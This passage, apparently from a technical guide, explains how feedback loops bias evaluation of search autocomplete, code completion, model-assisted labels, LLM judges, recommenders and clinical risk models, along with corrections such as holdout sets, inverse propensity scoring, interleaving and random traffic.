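Suggested searches can also distort data that someone else uses for another purpose. Google Flu Trends used counts of certain searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Google built it to predict reports from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which draw on laboratory surveillance. In the 2012–13 season, its estimates reached more than double the CDC's figure. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the problem had started earlier, with estimates too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011.

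The researchers showed that these errors were persistent and largely avoidable. One week's error helped predict the next week's. A simple forecast based on the CDC's earlier reports had about a third less error than Flu Trends, and a combination of the two had about half as much error as Flu Trends alone.

They also documented changes to Google's search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that it had started to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever and cough. Someone who searched for flu might then see a suggestion to search for flu treatments. Searches for treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the errors in Flu Trends.

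However, the claim that these changes caused the errors is a conjecture. Lazer and colleagues called changes to the search engine a more likely cause than a media panic, because the errors had lasted more than two years and earlier scares hadn't caused similar problems. But they had no comparison group of users who didn't see the suggestions, and Google had never documented the 45 search terms in its model. The model also had a weakness unrelated to suggestions. Some of its terms probably matched the data by chance, because Google had picked the best matches from 50 million search terms to fit only 1,152 data points.

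The suggestions came from the search engine and not from the flu model, so Flu Trends isn't strictly a case of feedback, but it shows the value of an outside reference. The CDC's figures didn't depend on what people typed into Google, so the inflated search counts showed up as error. If Google had checked the estimates only against other search data, both might have risen together.

### Code completion and writing aids

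Acceptance is an even weaker label for longer suggestions, because people often accept text and then change it. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) defines the accept rate as the share of displayed completions that programmers accept with the Tab key. Its preferred metric is the ratio of completed code, the share of all symbols written that came from completions. A model can raise either figure by getting people to accept worse code than they would have written.

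Counting Tab presses also misses some of a model's influence. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) describes students who accepted suggestions slowly, by typing them out. They changed the code immediately after completing the suggestion in 53 of 71 such cases, and they started typing and then pressed Tab in only 10. A log of Tab presses would therefore record most of this code as the students' own work.

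Counting the text that survives editing is an improvement because it can reveal problems that acceptance counts miss. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) describes randomised tests of Microsoft's coding assistant that measured both acceptances and the characters that users kept. In one test, a single new model replaced the two models then in use. Accepted suggestions per user rose by 2.9%, which was well within the margin of error, but the accepted characters still in place after 30 seconds fell by 13.3%. After five minutes the drop was 11.6%. Dividing the 30-second average by the average number of acceptances gives roughly 16% fewer retained characters per acceptance.

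Retained characters are also an imperfect measure. The count can rise or fall with the length of the suggestions, even if people delete the same proportion. The interface also affects how people respond to suggestions. Gong and colleagues kept the model the same but stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again in another form, which cut dismissed suggestions by 22%. An evaluator who compares two models therefore has to keep the display rules the same.

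One of Microsoft's offline tests illustrates the difficulty of reusing old responses. It contains equal numbers of situations in which users had accepted an earlier model's suggestion, rejected it or received none. A language model judges a new model's suggestions in these situations, given the earlier suggestion and the user's response. Versions with a higher ratio of predicted acceptances to rejections tended to be dismissed less often in live use (rank correlations of −0.71 and −0.45 in two phases of development). But the ratio's correlation with characters retained after 30 seconds was 0.06 in one phase and −0.55 in the other. Each phase had only about ten versions, and none of these correlations was significant after correction for multiple tests. The test may help to avoid annoying suggestions, but there is little evidence that it identifies code people will keep.

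Writing aids raise a similar issue. Suppose an assistant drafts a 100-word email and the user changes 10 words before sending it. The draft matches 90% of the final text. Another model might have written an equally good email in different words and matched only 40%, so the finished emails are an unfair answer key for a model that didn't draft them. The amount of text kept can help compare two assistants in a live test, where people edit each assistant's own drafts, although someone in a hurry may keep a mediocre sentence.

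### Labels made after seeing a model's draft

Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when annotators saw its suggestions. Llama's score also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79, when crowdworkers saw Llama's suggestions instead. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the effect.

Suggestions also make agreement between annotators a less reliable check on label quality. Without suggestions, all five workers chose only 8% of GPT-4's labels. When the interface highlighted those labels in advance, all five chose 38%. High agreement is usually evidence that labels are reliable, but here the workers had all seen the same suggestions. The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the labels. "Basing decisions on data", one of the reasons people gave for their vaccine decisions, went from 4 occurrences to 19.

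A model's suggestions may sway experts too. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four policy experts to assign topics to interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript unaided and another with GPT-4's suggestions, and each transcript had at least one expert in each condition. Measured against the unaided experts' labels, the model's precision (the share of its labels that the experts also assigned) was 44.0%, and its recall (the share of the experts' labels that it also assigned) was 57.7%. Measured against the labels of experts who had seen its suggestions, the figures were 71.4% and 79.5%. The study was small, and the results varied a lot between transcripts. Precision rose from 31.4% to 84.9% on one but only from 68.4% to 71.1% on another.

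Part of the increase may be a real improvement in the labels, because a suggestion can alert a reader to a topic they missed. To find out, an evaluator could ask another expert to choose between the two sets of labels without knowing which was which. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, so it is easy to see why a team would want to use them. (Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers did not get faster.)

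Reviewers may be better at removing labels than at noticing what a draft leaves out. When the experts drew up the list of topics in an earlier stage of Choi and colleagues' study, the two who saw the model's list settled on 12 topics, while the two who worked unaided settled on 27. The model's list had entirely missed 5 of the 20 topics that all four experts eventually agreed on. A test set built from the model's draft could therefore lack the cases that would reveal what the model missed.

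*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel et al., 2025) proposes planting wrong labels among the suggestions to see whether annotators catch them. Suppose annotators approve 50 of 200 planted errors, or 25%. If the model is wrong in 20% of cases and annotators also approve 25% of those errors, its measured accuracy will be 85% instead of 80%. The real inflation is probably larger, since a model's own mistakes tend to be more plausible than planted ones.

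### When a related model writes or grades the labels

In the most extreme case, a language model replaces the human annotator, and the system under test uses the same model or a related one. Dietz and colleagues tested this with UMBRELA, a tool that uses a language model to grade how relevant a document is to a query. They took the 60 best search systems from a 2024 competition, reordered each system's results by UMBRELA's grades, and then used UMBRELA to score the new order. The score, NDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the most relevant documents come first. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human grades. The UMBRELA-based and human-based scores ranked 8% of system pairs in opposite orders before the reordering and 18% after it.

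The reordering did improve the results by human standards, so a developer would have had good reason to use it. But using UMBRELA's grades to measure the improvement would be a mistake.

A judge may also favour systems that merely work in a similar way. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, compared search rankings by language models with "oracle" rankings built from human relevance labels. On one dataset, human labels gave the perfect oracle an NDCG of 0.892 and the best language-model ranker 0.747. Labels from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reversed the order, giving the oracle 0.864 and the language-model ranker 0.947. The human scoring was itself circular, because the same labels were used to build the oracle, so the reversal doesn't prove that the human labels were right in every disputed case. It does show that a team could reach opposite conclusions depending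 on whether people or a language model graded the results.

The same researchers found no sign that Gemini preferred documents rewritten by a related model. Other work does find favouritism towards related models, but differences in answer quality can easily hide it or be mistaken for it. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four open-weight families judged pairs of answers. The Yi judge looked impartial because it gave Yi's answers 49.7% support and the other families' answers 50.1% on average. But judges from the other families gave Yi's answers only 42.1%. Yi's answers were relatively weak, which had hidden a preference of 7.6 percentage points. Across the four families the average preference was 6.7 points, and controlling for human judgements of quality barely changed the result.

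Hiding the models' names is sensible but may not be enough. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) asked ten models to judge choices from a shared pool of story requirements, which removed differences in writing style. With authorship hidden, the judges no longer preferred their own choices. Labeling a choice as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another's lowered it, even when the label was false. Awuni and colleagues used ordinary text. Their judges found text from their own model family more predictable, and much of their preference for it was associated with that predictability. The two results are compatible if judges respond to familiar style as well as to explicit labels.

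A judge can also be related to a model indirectly, through the model's training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then used the same three models as judges. They measured how far a judge's win rate for the model trained on its own answers exceeded the average of two judges' win rates for that model, as a percentage of that average. If one judge gives a model 60% of wins and the other gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 20%. Averaged over the two judges in each pair, the excess reached 37.1% for GPT-4o and Gemini on one benchmark but stayed between −1.5% and 2.3% for GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias is far from universal. It grew with the share of model-written training data, which developers often don't disclose. A model can also bias a test by writing the questions, which *When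 LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) treats as a separate source of bias from grading.

Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. If every pair had that correlation, averaging all ten would reduce random error only as much as averaging about 3.5 independent judges (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)). In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only because the analysis ignored this correlation.

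### Building an independent test set

For a search box, the queries should come from a holdback group if possible. The procedure is as follows:

1. Exclude every query from a session in which the person saw suggestions, even if they ignored them. Someone may type out a suggestion by hand or remember it a minute later.
2. Exclude clicks on related or popular searches, and automated traffic. Report pasted queries separately, since autocomplete could not have helped with them.
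3. Sample the remaining queries by user, so that a few heavy users don't dominate. If no holdback group exists, use queries entered where autocomplete was inactive, but find out why it was inactive. If it fails mainly on old phones, weight the sample to match the site's normal mix of devices.
4. Take prefixes from recorded keystrokes and report results at several lengths. Artificial prefixes are a fallback when the log contains only finished queries.
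5. Let each ranker produce its own suggestions, and give it zero for a query that it fails to suggest. Calculate popularity from suggestion-free traffic too, or the old ranker's influence will return through the inputs.

The sample may need to be fairly large. Suppose the current MRR is 0.50, the evaluator wants to detect a 1% improvement (0.005), and the difference between two rankers' reciprocal ranks has a standard deviation of 0.3 across queries. The earlier sample-size rule gives 7.85 × 0.3² / 0.005², or about 28,000 queries from different users. A site with a million users could collect these fairly quickly from a 5% holdback group.

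It is still worth calculating the score on accepted suggestions, because a disagreement between the two scores can be informative.

| Score on accepted suggestions | Score on independent test set | Most likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The new ranker is better | Run an A/B test that includes purchases or repeat searches |
| Rises | Falls | The new ranker has learned to imitate the deployed one | Reject it |
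| Falls | Rises | The log penalises the new ranker for being different | Run a small A/B test before deciding |
| Falls | Falls | The new ranker is worse | Reject it |

These readings assume that the independent test set is sound. If it relies on artificial prefixes, as Walmart's general-search metric appears to, the evaluator should first repeat the comparison on real keystrokes. Averaging the two scores is not a good way to settle a disagreement between them. Walmart's even mix made a small gain on each metric, but both metrics are flawed, so the gains don't show that the mix serves users best.

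For code and writing, the equivalent is work that people produced with the assistant switched off. Evaluators can also test code by running it. Gong and colleagues removed passages from existing programs, asked the model to fill them in and checked the results with unit tests, which don't depend on whether anyone accepted a suggestion. But scores on this test correlated only weakly with how much code users kept, so it can't replace a live trial.

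Annotators should label a random sample before they see any draft, and the evaluator should report the model's score on that sample alone. Assisted annotators can label the rest if the team uses those labels only for training. If a language model has to grade, Dietz and colleagues recommend reserving one model family for that purpose, or using several judges and ignoring the vote of any judge related to the system under test. A sample of human grades is still necessary, because unrelated judges can make the same errors.

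## Evaluating a recommender from its own logs

A deployed recommender determines how often users see each item, and therefore how much information its log contains about that item. The log contains no clicks on items that were never displayed, and it is almost as uninformative about items displayed only a few times. If 10 people see an item and nobody clicks it, its true click rate could plausibly be anything up to 26%. After 1,000 displays without a click, the upper limit is 0.3%.

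According to *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), offline evaluation on such logs is still the dominant approach in recommender research, even though it neglects feedback and the effect of what users were shown. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) notes that live tests can take weeks, need millions of users to detect small effects and make the product worse for some people. Companies therefore use offline scores to choose the few models they test live. A live test may reveal that the offline score wrongly favoured a model, but a wrongly rejected model is never tested live, so nobody discovers the mistake.

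### Why the deployed model's score rises

A common offline test hides one item from a user's history and checks whether the model would recommend it from the rest. As de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2014) explain in *Reducing Offline Evaluation Bias in Recommendation Systems*, this test favours whichever algorithm is live. A team scores several algorithms and deploys the best. Its recommendations then prompt people to add certain items to their histories, and the next test hides some of those items, which the deployed algorithm can easily predict. Its score tends to rise over time even if the algorithm hasn't improved, so it will probably keep outscoring the alternatives.

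This process lay behind the changes of 25% and 33% in the scores of the two fixed lists at Viadeo. The researchers' remedy is to change how often the test hides each item. If a skill made up 2% of the hidden items before a campaign and 4% afterwards, a weight of about one half restores its earlier share. In general, if the test would have hidden item *i* from user *u* with probability *P*(*i*|*u*), the new probability is:

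*P*(*i*|*u*, ω) = ω*ᵢ* *P*(*i*|*u*) / Σ*ⱼ* ω*ⱼ* *P*(*j*|*u*)

The sum covers all the items in the user's history. An optimiser chooses the weights ω that bring the overall mix of hidden items closest to the mix before the campaign. To save computing time, it adjusts only the weights of the items whose shares changed most.

Reweighting 20 of Viadeo's roughly 35,000 skills was enough to stabilise the score of the promoted list. More skills had to be reweighted for the unpromoted list, because its score had fallen through many small increases in the shares of other skills. The method worked less well for collaborative filtering, which recommends items that similar users have. In 2015, de Myttenaere and colleagues found that it reduced the campaigns' effect on two such algorithms but didn't remove it. The campaigns had also changed which skills appeared together in a profile, and weights on single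 items can't reverse that.

Reweighting also removes real changes in popularity. If a skill becomes more common because employers want it, its weight falls just as it would after a promotion. The method is therefore most useful for comparing scores before and after a short campaign, when little else has changed.

### When a few popular items decide the result

Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, tested 104 models on four public datasets. MovieLens and Netflix contain film ratings, Yahoo! contains song ratings, and Coat contains ratings by 290 people who shopped for a coat in a simulated online store. Yahoo! and Coat also include ratings of randomly chosen items, which provide a check on the ordinary test. About 5,400 Yahoo! users each rated 10 random songs, and each Coat participant rated 16 random coats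 and 24 they had picked themselves.

None of the datasets included propensities, so the researchers estimated them from popularity. They assumed that an item's propensity was the same for every user and proportional to *n* to the power (γ + 1)/2, where *n* is the item's number of ratings and γ is a constant fitted to each dataset. They separated the few items with the highest propensities from the rest. The table gives one pair of models for each dataset. The scores are NDCG, and the letters stand for standard recommendation algorithms.

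| Dataset and models | All test ratings | Without the most exposed items | Most exposed items only | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens: BPR, WMF | 0.373, 0.369 | 0.339, 0.350 | 0.695, 0.418 (4 items) | not available |
| Netflix: MMMF, MF | 0.269, 0.263 | 0.236, 0.242 | 0.271, 0.229 (18 items) | not available |
| Yahoo!: BPR, MF | 0.270, 0.266 | 0.218, 0.250 | 0.622, 0.330 (5 items) | 0.169, 0.172 |
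| Coat: GMF, SVD | 0.245, 0.244 | 0.199, 0.215 | 0.612, 0.434 (5 items) | 0.248, 0.264 |

The first model in each pair wins on the full test set, although its lead on Coat is not significant. The second model wins in every pair once the most exposed items are removed. On MovieLens, removing 4 of the 3,449 films, which held 1% of the test ratings, was enough to change which model won. The second model also wins on the random ratings from Yahoo! and Coat.

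Simpson's paradox usually means that a pattern holds within every group but reverses when the groups are combined. In a well-known medical example, one treatment for kidney stones had a higher success rate than another for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%), but a lower rate overall (78% against 83%) because doctors used it more often for harder cases. The recommender results fit this definition only loosely, since the first model in each pair was better at predicting the popular items, and the disagreement is about how much those items should count. Jadidinejad and colleagues weight each group's score by its share of the ratings, which puts WMF ahead on MovieLens by 0.351 to 0.344.

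This stratified score agreed somewhat better with the random ratings. The rank correlations imply that, ignoring ties, the ordinary test put about 81% of model pairs in the same order as the random ratings on Yahoo! and 60% on Coat. Stratification raised these figures to about 86% and 64%. The Coat figure is still not far above the 50% expected by chance. For lists of 10 or 20 songs on Yahoo!, stratification made no significant difference. Leaving out the most exposed items raised agreement on Coat to about 75%, but for lists of five songs on Yahoo! it lowered agreement from about 80% to 70%.

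The researchers also tried inverse propensity scoring, but its results did not agree significantly better with the random ratings than those of the ordinary test. They had to guess the propensities from popularity, so this is weak evidence about how well the method works with propensities from an exposure log.

### Inverse propensity scoring

Inverse propensity scoring weights each logged event by one over its propensity, so that rarely shown items count in full. Let *r* be the click rate that an item would have if the system always showed it. For display *t*, let *pₜ* be the item's propensity, let *sₜ* be 1 if the system showed the item and 0 otherwise, and let *cₜ* be 1 if someone clicked it and 0 otherwise. Over *n* displays, the estimate is:

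*r̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *sₜcₜ* / *pₜ*

To see why this works, take an item with a constant propensity *p*. The system shows it with probability *p*, and a person who sees it clicks with probability *r*, so the average of *sₜcₜ* is *pr*. Dividing by *p* leaves *r*. The estimate is therefore right on average, whatever the deployed system preferred, as long as *p* is correct and greater than zero. If *p* is constant, the standard error is:

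√[(*r*/*p* − *r*²) / *n*]

Suppose a page has room for one item. The system shows A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. People click A 10% of the times it is shown and B 15% of the times it is shown. The last column shows what happens if the system shows B only 1% of the time.

| In 10,000 displays | A | B | B, if shown 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 9,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Clicks | 900 | 150 | 15 |
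| Weighted estimate | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Standard error | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.039 |

Judged by total clicks, A looks six times as good as B. After weighting, B leads by 0.05, about four standard errors. If B were shown only 1% of the time, its lead would be barely larger than one standard error, and matching the original precision would take over nine times as many displays.

In this example, dividing each item's clicks by its own displays gives the same answers as weighting. Weighting becomes necessary when propensities differ between people. Suppose half the users are fans of B who click it 25% of the time, while the others click it 5% of the time, so its overall click rate would be 15% if everyone saw it. The system shows B in 18% of its displays to fans and 2% of its displays to others. In 10,000 displays, split evenly between the two groups, B gets 225 clicks from 900 displays to fans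 and 5 from 100 displays to others. Its simple click rate is 23%, because the system mostly showed it to people who like it. Weighting gives (225/0.18 + 5/0.02) / 10,000, or 15%.

To score a new model that picks one item for each person, an evaluator uses the displays in which the deployed system showed the item the new model would have chosen. Each of these gets a weight of one over its logged propensity, and the rest get zero. The weights should average about 1 across all displays. If the log gives item B's propensity as 10% but an editorial rule has cut it to 5%, the weights for "always show B" will average 0.5, and the estimate will be half what it should be. An average near 1 is necessary but doesn't prove that every propensity is right.

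The method can't score a choice that the deployed system would never make. It also works badly for complete lists. There are nearly 10³⁰ ways to choose and order 10 items from 1,000, so a new model's exact list will almost never appear in the log. Evaluators usually weight individual items or positions instead, which requires further assumptions about how people read a list.

#### Clipping and doubly robust estimates

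Clipping limits the largest weights by replacing any propensity below a threshold with the threshold. Suppose B has a propensity of 1% and the threshold is 5%. B's standard error falls from 0.039 to 0.008, but its estimate falls from 0.15 to 0.03. The clipped estimate looks precise and puts B far behind A. Clipping restores some of the deployed system's advantage, so an evaluator should try several thresholds and distrust a ranking that changes with the threshold.

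A doubly robust estimate starts with a model's prediction of the click rate, *m*, and uses the log to correct it:

*r̂* = *m* + (1/*n*) Σ *sₜ*(*cₜ* − *m*) / *pₜ*

If the click model predicts 12% for B, 100 displays should produce 12 clicks. They produce 15, and weighting the three extra clicks by 100 adds 0.03 to the predicted 0.12, which gives 0.15 again. The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the click model is correct. In this example the standard error falls only from 0.039 to 0.036, because whether a particular person clicks is mostly chance. It falls more when the click model can predict much of the difference between individual cases.

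### Position bias

An item can be on the page without anyone noticing it. Position bias is the part of presentation bias that comes from placement. The usual way to correct for it is the position-based model, which assumes that:

probability of a click at position *k* = *eₖ* × relevance

Here *eₖ* is the probability that someone looks at position *k*, and relevance is the probability that they click the item after looking. An evaluator can use *eₖ* as the propensity and weight each click at that position by 1/*eₖ*.

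The average click rate at each position is a poor estimate of *eₖ* because a good ranker puts better items higher. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) reports an experiment that separated attention from quality. For a week, a search engine for scientific articles swapped its top result with one at a random position among the first 21. If top results normally get clicks in 20% of searches but only 5% after moving to fifth place, people look at fifth place a quarter as often, so a click there should count four times as much. In the experiment, the lowest estimate of *eₖ* was about 0.12 times the value for first place, which gives a weight of roughly 8.

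They used these weights to train a ranker on three weeks of clicks, then compared it in live use with one trained on the same clicks without weights. People preferred the weighted ranker's results in 95 searches and the other's in 60, with 102 ties. In simulations, overestimating how much attention low positions get did little harm, but underestimating it could do a lot, because a few clicks then get enormous weights.

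Swaps make some results worse, and a site may not need them if it has already tested several rankers. If one ranker places a document third and another places it fifth, randomly assigning users to the rankers has the same effect as a swap. In *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2019) combined all such differences between three rankers in a search engine for scientific papers. The estimates were close to those from a swap experiment and more precise for the same number of searches. The method also worked for Google Drive's search, even though the two rankers there gave the same top five results for 75% of queries. Estimates based on each position's average click rate were far off. Combining logs from different periods is riskier than using a randomised test, because people may have searched for different things in each period.

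The position-based model is a simplification, because people may click the top result out of trust in the ranker, even after looking at better results below. Correcting for position also doesn't help evaluate items that were never shown.

More accurate weights don't always raise engagement. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (Dzhoha, Vlasov and colleagues, 2024) describes a ranker at the online fashion retailer Zalando that learned the effect of position separately from each item's appeal. In an A/B test, its top six recommendations were on average 5.7% less popular than the old ranker's, but engagement and financial results didn't change significantly. In offline evaluation, its score weighted by inverse propensity didn't differ significantly from the old ranker's either, and its unweighted share of relevant items in the top six was 0.15% lower.

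### Showing some results at random

Pinterest found that feedback could stop a recommender from improving. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (Liu, Rogers et al., 2017) describes a feature that recommends images, called pins, related to the one a user is viewing. The first version collected about 1,000 candidates and showed them without a learned ranking. Pinterest used the log from that version to train its first ranking model, which made users over 30% more likely to save and click results.

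In the following months, the log recorded responses only to pins that this model had ranked highly. When the team trained a new model with the same inputs on the latest data, it couldn't beat the one already in use. They suspected that the training data no longer resembled the candidates the model had to rank, because most of the poor ones had disappeared from the log. Pinterest already corrected for position by comparing a pin's clicks with the number expected for the places where it had appeared, but this couldn't supply responses to pins that nobody saw.

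The team therefore answered a small percentage of requests with results drawn at random from all the candidates and shown in random order. Models trained on this much smaller dataset performed better than those trained on the ordinary log. The paper doesn't report the size of the improvement or the exact share of traffic. Because the candidates had already been selected as likely to be related, the data can't show whether Pinterest was overlooking good pins at that earlier stage.

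The same kind of data can serve as a test set. Suppose a site gets 10 million requests a month, randomises 1% of them, and fills 10 places from a pool of 1,000 items. Each item is then shown about 1,000 times. At a click rate of 2%, the standard error for one item is about 0.4 percentage points, which is too large to rank similar items but small enough to compare models or broad categories.

#### What random data reveals about ordinary logs

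In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used randomly inserted videos to measure how misleading ordinary logs can be. They used KuaiRand, a public dataset from a short-video app. In a random sample of requests, the app had replaced one recommended video with another drawn from a pool of 7,583. They compared how the same 12,472 users responded to the same 5,486 videos in the ordinary log and in the log of inserted videos, though a given user didn't necessarily see a given video in both.

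On average, people watched 34% of a video's length when the recommender had chosen it and 13% when it was inserted at random. The log of recommended videos and the log of random insertions still ranked the 38 content categories similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.78 and seven of the ten most-watched categories in common. A manager could therefore have used the ordinary recommendation log to get a rough idea of which categories were popular.

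The researchers tried a simple correction that subtracts each user's average and then adjusts the overall level to match the random data. It reduced the average error in a category's watch rate by 80%, but by only 21% once they set aside the difference in overall level, and it did not reliably improve the ranking of categories. Separate corrections for each category worked better. When the researchers estimated these from nine days of random insertions and applied them to the following eight days, the average error was 0.025, compared with 0.053 for a single correction to all categories. A short period of random traffic can therefore remain useful after it ends, though this test covered only about a week.

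About 73% of the gap between random and recommended videos came from different responses to the same videos, and the rest came from showing some videos more often than others. The log doesn't record where each video appeared in the list, so position may explain part of the gap.

Researchers without a product of their own can use KuaiRand or the random ratings from Yahoo! and Coat. KuaiRec covers nearly every pairing of a small group of users and videos, so few responses are missing. But such datasets are usually small and become outdated. Someone asked to rate a random song also isn't in the same situation as someone looking for music. These datasets are better for checking a correction method than for choosing a model for a particular site.

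#### The objection that randomisation harms users

de Myttenaere and colleagues preferred reweighting partly because random recommendations are less relevant and can damage a company's image and revenue. The cost to users is real, but a site can keep it small. If ordinary recommendations have a click rate of 10% and random ones 4%, randomising 1% of requests lowers the overall rate to 9.94%. Pinterest also spread the burden by giving each user random results for only a few requests. Other sites can replace one item in a list, as the app behind KuaiRand did, or swap two items that would both have appeared anyway.

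Never randomising can also leave users worse off. In the example with A and B, a system that always shows A gives everyone the worse item and never collects the evidence that would reveal the mistake. This is a good reason to try unfamiliar items, but not unsafe ones. If some items could cause serious harm, the site should remove them from the random pool, even though it then can't estimate how people would respond to them.

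### Comparing models in live use

Interleaving combines two rankers' results in a single list and records which ranker's items people choose. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*, describe a version that works as follows:

1. Run both rankers for the same search.
2. Flip a coin to decide which ranker will go first in every pair.
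3. Take the next unused listing from each ranker. If they differ, place them next to each other and record which ranker supplied each one. If they are the same, add the listing once and give neither ranker credit for it.
4. Repeat until the list is full, then count which ranker's listings the user books.

In interleaving, each ranker is equally likely to go first, so position bias affects both equally. Airbnb needed about one-fiftieth as much traffic with interleaving as with an A/B test to get the same statistical power. In one experiment, which moved a random listing to the top of the results, interleaving detected the drop in bookings from one day's data on part of the traffic, while the A/B test took weeks.

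Across 29 comparisons, interleaving and A/B tests pointed in the same direction 82% of the time. Some disagreements may have been chance, but one had a clear cause. A new ranker accepted a lower booking probability to meet another objective, and the A/B test found no effect on bookings. In the interleaved list, the old ranker's listings appeared beside the new ones and looked more attractive, so the new ranker appeared to perform much worse. Interleaving is therefore unsuitable for rankers meant to improve the whole list, for example by making it more varied.

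Airbnb's other method, which it calls counterfactual evaluation, runs both rankers but shows each user results from only one. It then checks where the other ranker would have placed the listing that the user booked. People can book only what they see, which favours the ranker whose results are shown. But each ranker has this advantage with half the users, so it should largely cancel out. The most sensitive measure needed as little as a hundredth of an A/B test's traffic. The method worked less well when one ranker made much better use of recent clicks, because that ranker could learn from clicks on the other ranker's results.

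A/B tests remain the standard for a final decision, but they can favour the model already in use. Zheng and Zhao (2025) report in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* that these tests often underestimate a new model, because it usually depends on data shaped by the old one and serves only a small group during the test. If the new model's advantage grows as it receives more traffic, the first test probably underestimated it.

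### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they cost and in how an evaluator can tell that they have failed.

| Method | Cost | Main assumption | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random traffic | Worse results for some requests | The random pool includes what the new model would show | Items in the pool don't appear equally often |
| Inverse propensity scoring | Accurate logging and a lot of data | The deployed system sometimes makes the new model's choices, and the log has the right propensities | Weights don't average about 1, or a few clicks decide the result |
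| Weight clipping | Bias against rarely shown items | Those items matter little to the comparison | The ranking changes with the threshold |
| Doubly robust estimate | Building and maintaining a click model | Either the propensities or the click model is right | The result changes a lot with a different click model |
| Interleaving | Running two rankers for each request | An item's appeal doesn't depend on the items around it | A/B tests repeatedly give the opposite result |
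| Online A/B test | Weeks of traffic and a worse product for some users | The groups don't affect each other, and the new model has had enough data to learn from | The result changes with the share of traffic |
| Fully observed or random dataset | Expensive to collect, often small or old | People respond as they would in the real product | Models that win on it lose in live tests |

Most sites should start by logging propensities and randomising a small share of requests. They can then use inverse propensity scoring to rule out clearly bad models, with clipped and doubly robust versions as checks. If the deployed system rarely shows what a new model would choose, the evaluator should treat the new model's offline score as unknown, not low, and test the model on a little live traffic. Interleaving does this quickly for rankers that score items separately, but an A/B test is safer for a model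 that changes the whole list.

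## Predictions that change the outcome they are scored on

A recommender's log contains no responses to items that nobody saw. Hospital records usually contain an outcome for every patient, but if doctors acted on a prediction, the recorded outcome may differ from what would have happened without the prediction.

Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. A model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents half of the 80 deteriorations. The records then show 60 patients who deteriorated, 40 of them flagged and 20 not.

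| Measure | If nobody had acted on the flags | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of flagged patients who deteriorate) | 80 of 200, or 40% | 40 of 200, or 20% |
| Sensitivity (share of deteriorating patients whom the model flags) | 80 of 100, or 80% | 40 of 60, or 67% |
| Specificity (share of other patients whom the model leaves unflagged) | 780 of 900, or 87% | 780 of 940, or 83% |
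| Negative predictive value (share of unflagged patients who stay well) | 780 of 800, or 97.5% | 780 of 800, or 97.5% |

The model flagged the same patients in both columns, so it is as accurate as before. A second hospital where doctors ignored the flags would record the figures in the middle column. The model would then appear to work better there than at the first hospital, even though it helped no patients there.

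The records can also mislead an evaluator who is choosing between models. Suppose a second model also flags 200 patients, including the 20 at-risk patients that the first model missed but only 40 of the 80 that it found. The second model would catch 60 of the 100 patients at risk, compared with 80 for the first. In the records, however, half of the 40 patients that both models found stayed well because doctors had treated them, so the second model gets credit for 40 of the 60 recorded deteriorations, the same number as the first model.

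Doctors treated only flagged patients here, so negative predictive value doesn't change. The inflated values in the readmission study by Feng and colleagues come from a different calculation, which covers only patients who received a particular treatment. Doctors had chosen those patients for it partly because their risk was low.

### How far measured accuracy can fall

Medical researchers call a treatment that alters the label in this way a confounding medical intervention. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated the effect on a published model that uses electronic health records. They altered the data in two steps:

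1. If the model flagged a patient who had received no intervention, they added one with a set probability, the intervention frequency.
2. If that patient had suffered the bad outcome, they erased it with a second probability, the intervention effectiveness.

The hospital example has a frequency of 100% and an effectiveness of 50%.

They then measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. As frequency and effectiveness increased, the model's AUROC fell from 0.86 on the original data to as low as 0.24. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across different levels of sensitivity, fell from 0.36 to 0.00.

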